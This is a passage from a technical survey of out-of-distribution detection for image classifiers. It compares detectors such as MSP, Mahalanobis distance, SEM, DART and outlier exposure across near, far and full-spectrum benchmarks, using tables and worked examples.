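A deployed detector may receive a mix of blurred photographs, drawings and new objects, and its user will often want to reject only the new objects. Full-spectrum detection tests for this by adding covariate-shifted ID inputs to the familiar group. The ImageNet-R column above covers only the hard part of this task because it leaves out ordinary photographs of known classes. All seven scores fall below 50%. ViM gives the rendition of a known class a higher novelty score than the photograph of an unknown class in about 64% of pairs.

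One could object that classifiers often misread drawings, and that a detector is right to be suspicious of an image that the classifier gets wrong. This explains only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, and then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected:

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C, with blur, noise and other corruptions (%) |
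|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |

ViM would throw away more than four in five corrupted photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

OpenOOD v1.5 has a full-spectrum version of its ImageNet tests. Zhang and colleagues kept the novel images and added three sets of shifted images of familiar classes: 10,000 corrupted images sampled from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same thousand classes. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points for most detectors.

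The averages conceal how badly detectors do on the shifted images themselves. The familiar group contains 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones, and the AUROC for a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their sizes. MSP scores 76.02% in the ordinary near test and 60.79% in the full-spectrum one, so its AUROC $x$ on the shifted images alone must satisfy

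$$60.79 \approx \tfrac{45}{95} \cdot 76.02 + \tfrac{50}{95} \cdot x,$$

which gives $x \approx 47$. The same calculation for three other methods gives:

| Score | Ordinary near test (%) | Full-spectrum near test (%) | Implied for shifted familiar images alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 50 |
| GradNorm (based on gradient size) | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53 |
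| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60 |

MOS has the smallest drop of any method in the benchmark. It groups related known classes and adds an "others" label to each group. In training, the model learns to label an image with its class in the group that contains that class, and with "others" in every other group. The novelty score is the smallest "others" probability across the groups, so an image gets a low score if "others" has a low probability in at least one group.

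This probably makes MOS less sensitive to changes of style. If a painting of a terrier leads the network to give five dog breeds a probability of 0.19 each and "others" the remaining 0.05, the MSP novelty score is 0.81, but the MOS score is at most 0.05 because the five breeds together get 0.95. The same property should make a new breed of dog hard to detect, which is consistent with MOS starting more than three points below MSP in the ordinary near test. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the grouping is why MOS is more stable, and part of its small drop may reflect its low starting point.

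Data augmentation also helps. Training with AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum near score from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best full-spectrum near score in the benchmark. The best ordinary near score, 82.16%, is still more than 12 points higher.

### Subtracting the style

A different approach is to estimate how unusual an image's style is and remove that part from the score. This is the idea behind SEM, which Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed together with the full-spectrum setting. They assume that an image's features $x$ consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Dividing by the style part leaves the semantic one:

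$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

SEM estimates $p(x)$ by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the features near the network's output. It estimates $p(x_n)$ by fitting another mixture to the first-layer means and standard deviations, which were almost enough to solve the MNIST benchmark. The method also fine-tunes the network with blended images to make the style estimate more precise. A high SEM value means that an image is familiar.

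These invented values for a CIFAR-10 classifier show how the subtraction works:

| Input | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | −10 | −3 | −7 |
| Blurred dog | −14 | −7 | −7 |
| Wolf | −14 | −3 | −11 |
| Handwritten digit | −18 | −12 | −6 |

The blurred dog and the wolf are equally novel by $p(x)$ alone. After the subtraction, the blurred dog is as familiar as the ordinary one, and the wolf is more novel than both. But the handwritten digit now looks more familiar than any dog, because SEM has discounted its strange style, which was the best evidence that it was novel.

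SEM did well on three full-spectrum benchmarks. The first treats MNIST digits as known and house numbers as shifted versions of them, although house numbers are novel for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The second uses CIFAR-10, with corrupted images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes as the shifted inputs. In the third, the known images are chest X-rays from one image bank, with and without COVID-19, and the shifted ones come from other hospitals. The AUROCs, near first and far second, are:

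| Score | Digits (%) | Objects (%) | Chest X-rays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 36.12 / 54.93 | 71.55 / 72.27 | 21.70 / 29.73 |
| Energy | 31.56 / 54.20 | 65.91 / 67.01 | 45.47 / 53.20 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.76 / 67.53 | 72.50 / 74.38 | 79.96 / 82.42 |
| SEM | 88.47 / 69.73 | 75.73 / 78.42 | 97.24 / 81.72 |

SEM's disadvantage appears mostly on far inputs. In the ordinary digits test, which has no shifted familiar images, energy has a far AUROC of 99.84% and SEM 94.18%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known digits, energy wrongly accepts 0.4% of far images and SEM 53%. In the full-spectrum test on objects, SEM accepts 99.7% of the handwritten digits at the same 95% setting, much as one would expect from the invented example.

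SEM's gains on near inputs may not carry over to other tests. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it scored only 42.3% on the open-set splits, where the new classes share the style of the known ones, so there is no change of style to subtract. The chest X-ray result also depends on a questionable label. One of the two near-OOD sets consists of CT scans of COVID-19 patients, but the disease is the same as in the known images and only the type of scan is new.

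### New scanners and new diseases

Medical imaging makes the distinction a practical one, because hospitals can change their equipment while the diseases stay the same. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) is a set of three medical benchmarks, each with its own classifier:

| Benchmark | Known images | Changed conditions | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | Cells from breast tumour slides | The same tumour type with other scanners or staining | Cells from six other tumour types, human and canine | Slides with a different kind of stain; breast cells collected by needle |
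| Gallbladder surgery | Video frames without smoke | Frames with smoke | Operations with other instruments | Polyps in the colon; cataract surgery |
| Brain scans | T1-weighted MRI of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients | T2-weighted MRI; a different scanner | Stroke, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

The tissue benchmark comes closest to separating new classes from changed conditions. For two of the six other tumour types, the slides come from the same institute as the known slides and were made with the same hardware and staining protocol, so the type of cell is the main difference. For the other four, both the type of cell and the conditions differ.

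These are the average AUROCs for all the detectors of each kind that *OpenMIBOOD* includes:

| Kind of detector | Tumour tissue (%) | Gallbladder surgery (%) | Brain scans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 66.08 | 70.68 | 92.08 |
| Combined | 57.18 | 50.71 | 69.86 |
| Logit-based | 55.81 | 49.45 | 52.13 |

On brain scans, logit-based detectors do little better than guessing, while feature-based ones do well, though it is less clear what they detect. One of the best combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, including early ones. Its AUROC is more than 98% for both stroke and tumour patients, but only 49.67%, which is chance level, on near inputs for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. The stroke and tumour scans come from different collections than the known scans, and the tumour scans were preprocessed separately before release. A detector that uses early layers could be picking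 up those differences instead of the disease.

The averages are also not full-spectrum results. To show how unbalanced its data are, *OpenMIBOOD* compares 251 known test images of tissue with an average of 6,110 "cs-ID & OOD" samples, where cs-ID means covariate-shifted ID. This suggests that the evaluation groups changed conditions with new classes, in which case a detector is rewarded for flagging a new scanner. That could be the right policy in a hospital if the classifier is unreliable on the new scanner. But if the evaluation does group them, a high average doesn't show that a detector recognises new diseases.

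The labels are also debatable. T2-weighted MRI counts as a changed condition, while CT scans from the same study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease count as near-OOD. Both show the kinds of brain the classifier has learned to sort, and both look different from its training scans.

### Adapting to a shift that all inputs share

All the detectors described so far judge each image against a fixed standard, which goes out of date when conditions change. Fog on a road, for example, affects every image from a car's camera, whether the image shows a known vehicle or a new one. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DART for this situation. DART assumes that inputs arrive in unlabelled batches containing both known and new classes, and that both undergo the same change at the same time. It does not modify the classifier and needs no training data.

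They observed that, under a given corruption, the features of known and new images still lie on different sides along the line that joins their two averages. The line moves when the corruption changes, so DART has to keep finding it:

1. It computes MSP for the first batch, splits the batch at the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones, and averages the features of each part. This gives a "known" point $p_I$ and a "novel" point $p_O$.
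2. It scores each image in the next batch, with features $z$, by its relative distance to the two points:

$$\text{RDS}(z) = 1 - \frac{\lVert z - p_I \rVert}{\lVert z - p_I \rVert + \lVert z - p_O \rVert}.$$

3. It splits the batch by this score, drops outliers, averages each part again, and moves each point 20% of the way towards its new average.
4. Every tenth batch, it uses MSP to check whether the two points have changed places, and swaps them back if so.

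An image at distance 1 from the known point and 3 from the novel point scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$, where a high score means the image is familiar. DART computes this score in several layers and averages the results, because different corruptions degrade the features of different layers.

Lee and colleagues tested it with ImageNet as the known data and five sets of novel images, in batches of 100 known and 100 novel images. They applied 15 corruptions at the highest severity to both groups. The average AUROCs for a RegNet, a large convolutional network, were:

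| Score | Corrupted images (%) | Clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.81 | 86.94 |
| ODIN (adjusts the input before a softmax score) | 80.01 | 81.86 |
| ViM | 30.28 | 87.60 |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.77 | 75.87 |
| DART | 89.05 | 96.13 |

ViM and the nearest-neighbour distance rely on statistics from clean training images. On corrupted images they do worse than chance, so they usually rank the known image as the more novel one. DART beats every other method in the comparison on both clean and corrupted images.

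DART's advantage varies by dataset. On corrupted ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs of unknown classes, DART scores 66.63% and the best alternative 65.83%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a method that stores training features has a higher average AUROC under corruption than DART, 83.56% against 77.69%. DART's large gains come from images of scenes, textures and living species. These images still differ from ImageNet in source and composition when both groups are blurred equally, so the line that DART finds may partly separate one photograph collection from another.

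The method also needs enough novel images to locate the novel point. In a test with a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist, the AUROC fell from 96.46% to 70.31% when the share of known images in each batch rose from 50% to 90%. Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC at 90% to 96.21% by starting with five balanced batches and updating the points more slowly. In a real stream, however, nobody may know which early batches are balanced, and novel inputs may be rare from the start.

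DART's most important assumption is that the known and novel images share the same shift. When the known images had the most severe corruption and the novel ones a milder version, the AUROC fell below 0.4%. DART had separated the two groups almost perfectly but mistaken each for the other. The check in step 4 probably failed because the badly corrupted known images got lower MSP scores than the mildly corrupted novel ones. Lee and colleagues consider such a difference in corruption unlikely when all the images come from one place at one time. However, full-spectrum tests also mix corrupted known images with clean novel ones, so DART's gains can't be assumed to carry over to them.

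## Why does the best detector differ between near and far tests?

On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, MSP beats the nearest-neighbour distance by about five points of AUROC on near inputs and loses to it by about five points on far ones. These are some of the results that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Score | Near (%) | Far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 76.99 | 86.38 |
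| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 |

ViM, which combines features and logits, reverses against MSP in the same way. CIDER is the sharpest case. It trains the network to spread its classes over a sphere, then scores inputs by nearest-neighbour distance. Among the seven special training methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet-1K, it has the best far score (92.18%) and the worst near score (68.97%).

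Not every pair reverses. ASH leads the table on both groups, and the plain Mahalanobis distance comes last on both. But ImageNet-1K is the only one of the benchmark's four versions where the same score is best on near and far inputs, if we count only scores that need no retraining:

| Known classes | Best on near inputs | Best on far inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour, 90.64% | ViM, 93.48% |
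| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit, 81.05% | Relative Mahalanobis, 82.92% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP after dividing the logits by a constant, 83.69% | ASH, 93.90% |
| ImageNet-1K | ASH, 78.17% | ASH, 95.74% |

Some of these wins are small. Maximum logit beats energy by 0.14 points on the CIFAR-100 near group, so which score wins there matters less than the pattern that logit-based scores do well on near inputs and feature-based scores do well on far inputs.

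### A small shift among a hundred features

Suppose a network has 100 features, which vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. It was trained on two classes, whose centres are at 0 and 12 on the first feature, $h_1$, and both at 0 on the other 99. The first class's score minus the second's is $6 - h_1$, so the network is 99.8% confident at either centre.

Two new classes now appear. The near class is centred at 4 on the first feature and 0 on the rest. The far class is centred at 2 on every feature.

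The squared Mahalanobis distance from a known input to its own class centre is a sum of 100 squared standard normal numbers. Its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. If a new class is shifted by $\delta_d$ on feature $d$, the mean becomes

$$100 + \sum_{d=1}^{100} \delta_d^2.$$

That gives $100 + 4^2 = 116$ for the near class and $100 + 100 \cdot 2^2 = 500$ for the far class. The near class is about one standard deviation above the mean of the known inputs, and the far class is well outside their range.

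MSP behaves differently because this classifier uses only the first feature. Its confidence is 88% at the centre of the near class and 98% at the centre of the far class. The resulting AUROCs are:

| Score | Near class (%) | Far class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all 100 features | 77 | almost 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance, first feature only | 99.5 | 86 |
| MSP | 99.8 | 92 |

In the near case, as in the earlier example, one feature is informative and the other 99 are irrelevant. In the far case, every feature is informative, and the evidence adds up faster than the noise. If $n$ features each shift by 2, the mean distance rises by $4n$, while the standard deviation for known inputs grows only with the square root of the number of features. MSP ignores 99 features, so it avoids their noise in the near case but misses most of the evidence in the far case. The nearest-neighbour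 distance also adds up differences over all the features, so the same reasoning applies to it.

The example isolates one mechanism and favours MSP. Unlike on ImageNet, MSP does better here on the near class than on the far one. If the near class were centred at −4 instead of 4, the distances would hardly change, but the classifier would be more confident about the near class than about the known ones, and MSP's AUROC would fall to 0.2%.

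### Relative Mahalanobis distance

An oracle needs the novel data to pick the right directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, instead use the training labels to discount features on which the known classes don't differ.

They fit two kinds of normal distribution to the training features. One, $p_k$, describes class $k$, with mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The other, $p_0$, describes the whole training set without regard to labels, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. Write $\text{MD}_k(h)$ and $\text{MD}_0(h)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distances to the two. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

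$$\log \frac{p_k(h)}{p_0(h)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{MD}_k(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is the relative Mahalanobis distance, and the novelty score is its smallest value over the known classes:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \min_k \big[\text{MD}_k(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)\big].$$

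If the features vary independently, with variance $\sigma_d^2$ inside each class and variance $b_d$ between the class means, feature $d$ contributes

$$\frac{(h_d - \mu_{k,d})^2}{\sigma_d^2} - \frac{(h_d - \mu_{0,d})^2}{\sigma_d^2 + b_d}.$$

When all the classes have the same mean on a feature, $b_d = 0$ and $\mu_{k,d} = \mu_{0,d}$, so the two fractions are equal and cancel for any value of $h_d$. In the example, this removes 99 features from the score. On the first feature, $b_1 = 36$, so the centre of the near class scores $16 - 4/37 \approx 15.9$ and the centre of a known class scores $0 - 36/37 \approx -1$. The near AUROC rises from 77% to above 99%.

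The cancellation lowers the AUROC on the far class from almost 100% to 88%, because 99 of its 100 shifts no longer count. A new class that differed from the known ones only on those 99 features would get an AUROC of 50%, however large the shift, even though the plain distance could detect it easily. A classifier of dog breeds, for example, might have a feature for fur that takes similar values in every breed. The relative distance would give that feature little weight, so it could miss a hairless animal that otherwise resembled one of the breeds.

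Real features fit this picture at least roughly. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, the novel images lay further away than known images in the 120 directions where the features varied most, and about as far away in the rest. Subtracting the background distance $\text{MD}_0$ raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. Used alone as a detector, $\text{MD}_0$ scored 52.88% on this test, although earlier work had found that it does well on far inputs such as house numbers. The relative distance therefore subtracts a quantity that helps detect far inputs but is nearly useless for near ones.

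They tested the method on four near tasks. Two of them pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The third uses DNA sequences from ten known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, and the fourth, CLINC, uses requests to a digital assistant, some of which match none of the known intents. BERT is a pretrained language model, and for the DNA task they pretrained a similar model on DNA. The AUROCs in percent are:

| Known against novel | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
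|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Bacterial DNA | Trained from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
| CLINC requests | BERT, pretrained only | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
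| CLINC requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |
| Bacterial DNA | BERT-style model, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |

The relative distance gains most over the plain distance in pretrained networks that have not yet learned the task. After fine-tuning, the plain distance matches or slightly beats the relative one on the images and the requests. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labelled data leaves mostly features that separate the classes, so the relative distance has little left to cancel. On the DNA task, by contrast, the plain distance's score fell from 66.19% to 53.10% as the test accuracy of the network, which was trained from scratch, rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. In five of the six rows that include both scores, the relative distance gains less than one point over MSP, and it never gains more than 2.5.

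All four tasks use near inputs, so they can't show a loss on far ones. On ImageNet-1K, the relative distance beats the plain distance by 22 points on near inputs and by 12 on far ones. The predicted loss on far inputs appears only against the nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which beat the relative distance there by 3.8 and 6.3 points but do worse than it on near inputs.

### Rankings across datasets and networks

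Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested whether any popular detector performs best on every pair of training and novel datasets. They trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and paired these with up to seven novel datasets. Excluding pairs with overlapping classes left 16. They trained every model the same way and did not tune any detector on novel images.

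The Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs. Both exceptions were near tests of a network trained on CIFAR-100, where the novel images were photographs of everyday objects from CIFAR-10 or from STL-10, which has almost the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the novel data, MSP scored 78.1% and the Mahalanobis distance 75.3%. With the same network design and training set but house numbers as the novel data, MSP scored 80.7% and the Mahalanobis distance 88.1%. The Mahalanobis distance won by three points when CIFAR-10 was known and CIFAR-100 was novel, so nearness alone doesn't decide the ranking.

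Six of its 14 wins also come from resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a scene dataset. Zhang and colleagues later left such versions out of their benchmark because they contain obvious artefacts. A distance computed over all the features may pick up these artefacts.

The amount of training data also changed the ranking. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the known images, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on seven pairs instead of 14, and ODIN on three instead of 12. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples.

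Tajwar and colleagues also built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that neither type of score is better in general. In one, the new class lies beyond a known class, away from the decision boundary, and MSP gets 0% while the distance to the nearest training example gets 100%. In the other, the new class lies near the boundary, close to a few stray members of a known class, and MSP gets 100% while the distance gets 32.5%. They conclude that the general detection problem is too broad, and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which one method consistently performs best.

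Testing in a narrower domain doesn't guarantee a clear winner. *MOOD* (2026) is a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, with 264 combinations of settings. Distance-based detectors are the strongest family there, but they come first in only 40% of settings, compared with the 20% expected by chance among the five groups tested. Even when the best distance-based detector is chosen for each setting, the average AUROC is 55.3%.

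Changing the network can reorder the detectors while the images stay the same. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, averaged AUROCs over six novel datasets, mostly far ones, for several networks trained on ImageNet-1K. ViT, Swin and DeiT are all vision transformers:

| Score | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT (%) | Swin (%) | DeiT (%) |
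|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.97 | 88.89 | 81.29 | 79.80 |
| Energy | 79.53 | 94.11 | 80.07 | 71.65 |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.43 | 92.60 | 85.08 | 82.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.36 | 94.27 | 87.86 | 83.98 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks last of the four detectors on the ResNet-50 and first on all three transformers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar change. ASH and ReAct both did much worse on transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance worked better on them. ASH's advantage on both near and far inputs has therefore been shown for only one family of networks.

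In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found one cause of these differences. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, so feature vectors within a class should have similar lengths. In many networks the lengths vary widely, both within and between classes, and the distance rates inputs with short feature vectors as familiar whether or not they are. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the method wrongly accepted 58.2% of images from NINCO, a near test set, when used with a SwinV2 transformer. With a ViT whose features fit the assumption, it wrongly accepted 31.3%, although the ViT was the less accurate classifier (84.5% against 87.1%).

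To fix this, they scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the means and the covariance. In tests on 44 ImageNet models, this consistently improved the Mahalanobis distance.

### Has newer work removed the reversal?

Scaling feature vectors makes a detector depend less on the network, but it doesn't address the noise from uninformative features. The method that Guo and colleagues propose, dynamic covariance calibration, comes closer to doing so. It scales the features and then adjusts the covariance separately for each input. Let $h_r$ be the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the directions where training features vary least. The method replaces $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma - h_r h_r^\top$, so with $r = h - \mu_k$ the squared distance becomes

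$$r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r - \frac{(r^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_r)^2}{p - 1}, \qquad p = h_r^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_r.$$

Guo and colleagues explain that shrinking the covariance makes the distance more sensitive in the low-variance directions. That holds when $p$ is below 1, but they report that $p$ is far above 1 in practice, in which case the second term reduces the distance. If the class mean has no component in the low-variance directions, $r^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_r = p$ and the subtracted term is about $p$, which is all that those directions contributed to the distance. The method may therefore help for much the same reason as the relative Mahalanobis distance, by removing directions that mostly add noise.

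They tested it on the four CIFAR near tasks of the OpenOOD benchmark. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | Without the adjustment (%) | With the adjustment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.78 | 79.83 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 84.71 | 85.48 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.37 | – |

The adjusted Mahalanobis distance gains 11 points but still trails the nearest-neighbour distance by more than five points. On CIFAR tests with mostly far datasets, it beats the nearest-neighbour distance by 2.4 points with one network and 2.6 with another. The two sets of tests use different networks, but the ranking again depends on the kind of novel input.

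The adjusted relative distance does slightly better than the nearest-neighbour distance on near inputs, but Guo and colleagues give no far results for it, and their near comparison includes neither MSP nor any ImageNet near set. Scaling may also account for much of the 11 points. On the mostly far CIFAR-10 tests, scaling the features alone raised the Mahalanobis distance's score from 85.9% to 95.19%, and the full method reached 96.83%.

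Another recent approach chooses directions by what the model responds to. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, measure how far a shift from the training distribution $p$ to a test distribution $q$ lines up with the gradient of the model's output $f$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[u(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)\big], \qquad u(x) = \nabla\big(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the direction in which inputs become more typical of $q$ relative to $p$.

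Suppose that $p$ is a standard normal distribution in the plane, $q$ is the same distribution shifted by $\delta$, and the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. The measure is then $\delta_2 - \delta_1$. A shift of $(1, -1)$ gives −2, while a shift of $(10, 10)$ gives 0, even though it moves the inputs much further from the training data. The 0 is correct if the aim is to find shifts that affect the model's output, but the measure would miss a new class that the model maps to the same output as a known one. Kozyra and Reinert state that the gains depend on the kind of shift.

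*Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026) still describes a trade-off between near and far detection as typical of any single score. According to the paper, far inputs activate fewer class-specific feature directions, which summaries of the whole feature vector can detect, while near inputs activate these directions much as known inputs do. The paper therefore supplements an existing detector with a signal based on the structure within each class.

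The example with 100 features shows why adding a score can work better than replacing one. Suppose a detector flags an input if either its MSP or its Mahalanobis distance is more extreme than it is for 97.5% of known inputs. This detector wrongly flags at most 5% of known inputs, and it catches about 98% of the near class and almost all of the far one. At the same 5% false alarm rate, MSP alone would catch only 64% of the far class, and the Mahalanobis distance alone about 30% of the near one. However, each added score requires stricter thresholds to keep the false alarm rate constant, and a combination doesn't always do well on both groups. For example, ViM combines two sources of information but still detects near inputs less well than MSP.

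### Reading an average over near and far sets

Many papers summarise a detector's performance with one average over all the novel datasets. In the figure that summarises their main result, Müller and Hein average over the five ImageNet sets in OpenOOD, two near and three far. The AUROC on a mixture of near and far inputs is the average of the near and far AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the mixture. The same is true for the mixed familiar images in full-spectrum tests.

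An average over datasets is therefore a guess about how often near inputs will occur. With the ImageNet-1K scores from the start of this section, different guesses give different rankings:

| Score | Near only (%) | Near and far groups count equally (%) | Five datasets count equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
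| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 80.6 | 82.5 |

MSP and the nearest-neighbour distance tie when the two groups count equally, although each leads by five points on one group. When each of two detectors wins on one group, their group scores determine the share of near inputs at which they break even. MSP leads ViM by 3.94 points on near inputs and trails it by 7.45 on far ones, so it is the better choice only if near inputs make up more than $7.45 / (3.94 + 7.45) \approx 65\%$ of the novel ones. A bird-identification app whose novel inputs are mostly photographs of unlisted species might exceed that share.

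One unusual dataset can also distort an average. In the results of Guo and colleagues, MSP averages 73.97% across six datasets with a ResNet-50. It scores 28.64% on ImageNet-O and more than 80% on each of the other five, and its average on those five is 83.0%.

The group scores depend on the detector's tuning and the test's design. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, Tajwar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance scored 88.1% and ODIN 81.2% with fixed settings. When they tuned both on novel images, ODIN scored 96.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 94.3%. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) proposes splitting a reported gain into a part that persists when the novel dataset changes and a part that does not.

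*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) documents a further risk with near tests. Some researchers make a near test by declaring one class in a dataset novel. If they don't remove that class from the data used to train the network and fit the detector, the class is not novel, and the near score reflects this mistake instead of the quality of the detector.

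## Does training on real outliers help with near ones?

A classifier keeps the features that lower its training loss, so one remedy for missing features is to change the loss. Outlier exposure, introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), does this by also training the classifier to be uncertain on a set of real outliers.

### What the loss rewards

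For a classifier with $K$ known classes and output probabilities $p_k$, the training loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first part is the usual classification loss, which falls as the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a higher probability. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, $1/K$. For example, if a ten-class network gives an outlier a 90% probability of being a dog and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the second part is 4.06. It falls to 2.30 if the network gives each class 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and usually fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten more passes through the known data.

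The loss has an exact minimum, which shows what the method can and can't teach. Write $q_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the densities of the known data and the training outliers. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data ends up with

$$p_k(x) = \pi(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{1-\pi(x)}{K}, \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, q_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

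where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true share of class $k$ among known inputs that look like $x$. If an image looks like a dog and $\pi = 0.9$, the network gives "dog" 91%. At $\pi = 0.1$ it gives 19%. The network therefore learns to tell known images from the *training* outliers. Where both densities are close to zero, the loss says nothing, and the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

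In the earlier two-number example, the known classes were centred at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the classifier confused a new class centred at $(3, 4)$ with the second known class. If training also includes outliers centred at $(3, 6)$, with the same spread, the network has to use the second number. The best possible network then gives the centre of the new class a top probability of just over 50% (the minimum with two classes is 50%). If the outliers are centred at $(12, 0)$ instead, that probability stays above 99.99%.

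### Why training and test outliers must not share classes

OpenOOD v1.5 bans shared classes so that a detector can't learn the test classes in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues followed a looser rule for their CIFAR classifiers. They drew the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that both CIFAR datasets come from, and removed only the images that appear in CIFAR, so other pictures of the same classes may remain.

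The outliers should not include the known classes either. If dog pictures are equally common in both sets after weighting, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the network gives the dog class a probability of only 55%, which makes a known class look novel.

### The gains on near inputs

The original paper reported large average gains over MSP. Its results on the test set closest to each known dataset are much more uneven (AUROC in percent):

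| Known classes | Closest test set | MSP | With outlier exposure | Average over all test sets, MSP | Average with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | 72.8 | 97.9 | 64.9 | 92.2 |

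The last two rows used the same source of outliers, the ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, these include close relatives of the 800 test classes. For the scene classifier, they are mostly pictures of objects, which a network can separate from scenes without learning how one kind of scene differs from another.

OpenOOD v1.5 separates the classes properly and reports near and far averages:

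| Known classes | Near, MSP (%) | Near, outlier exposure (%) | Far, MSP (%) | Far, outlier exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

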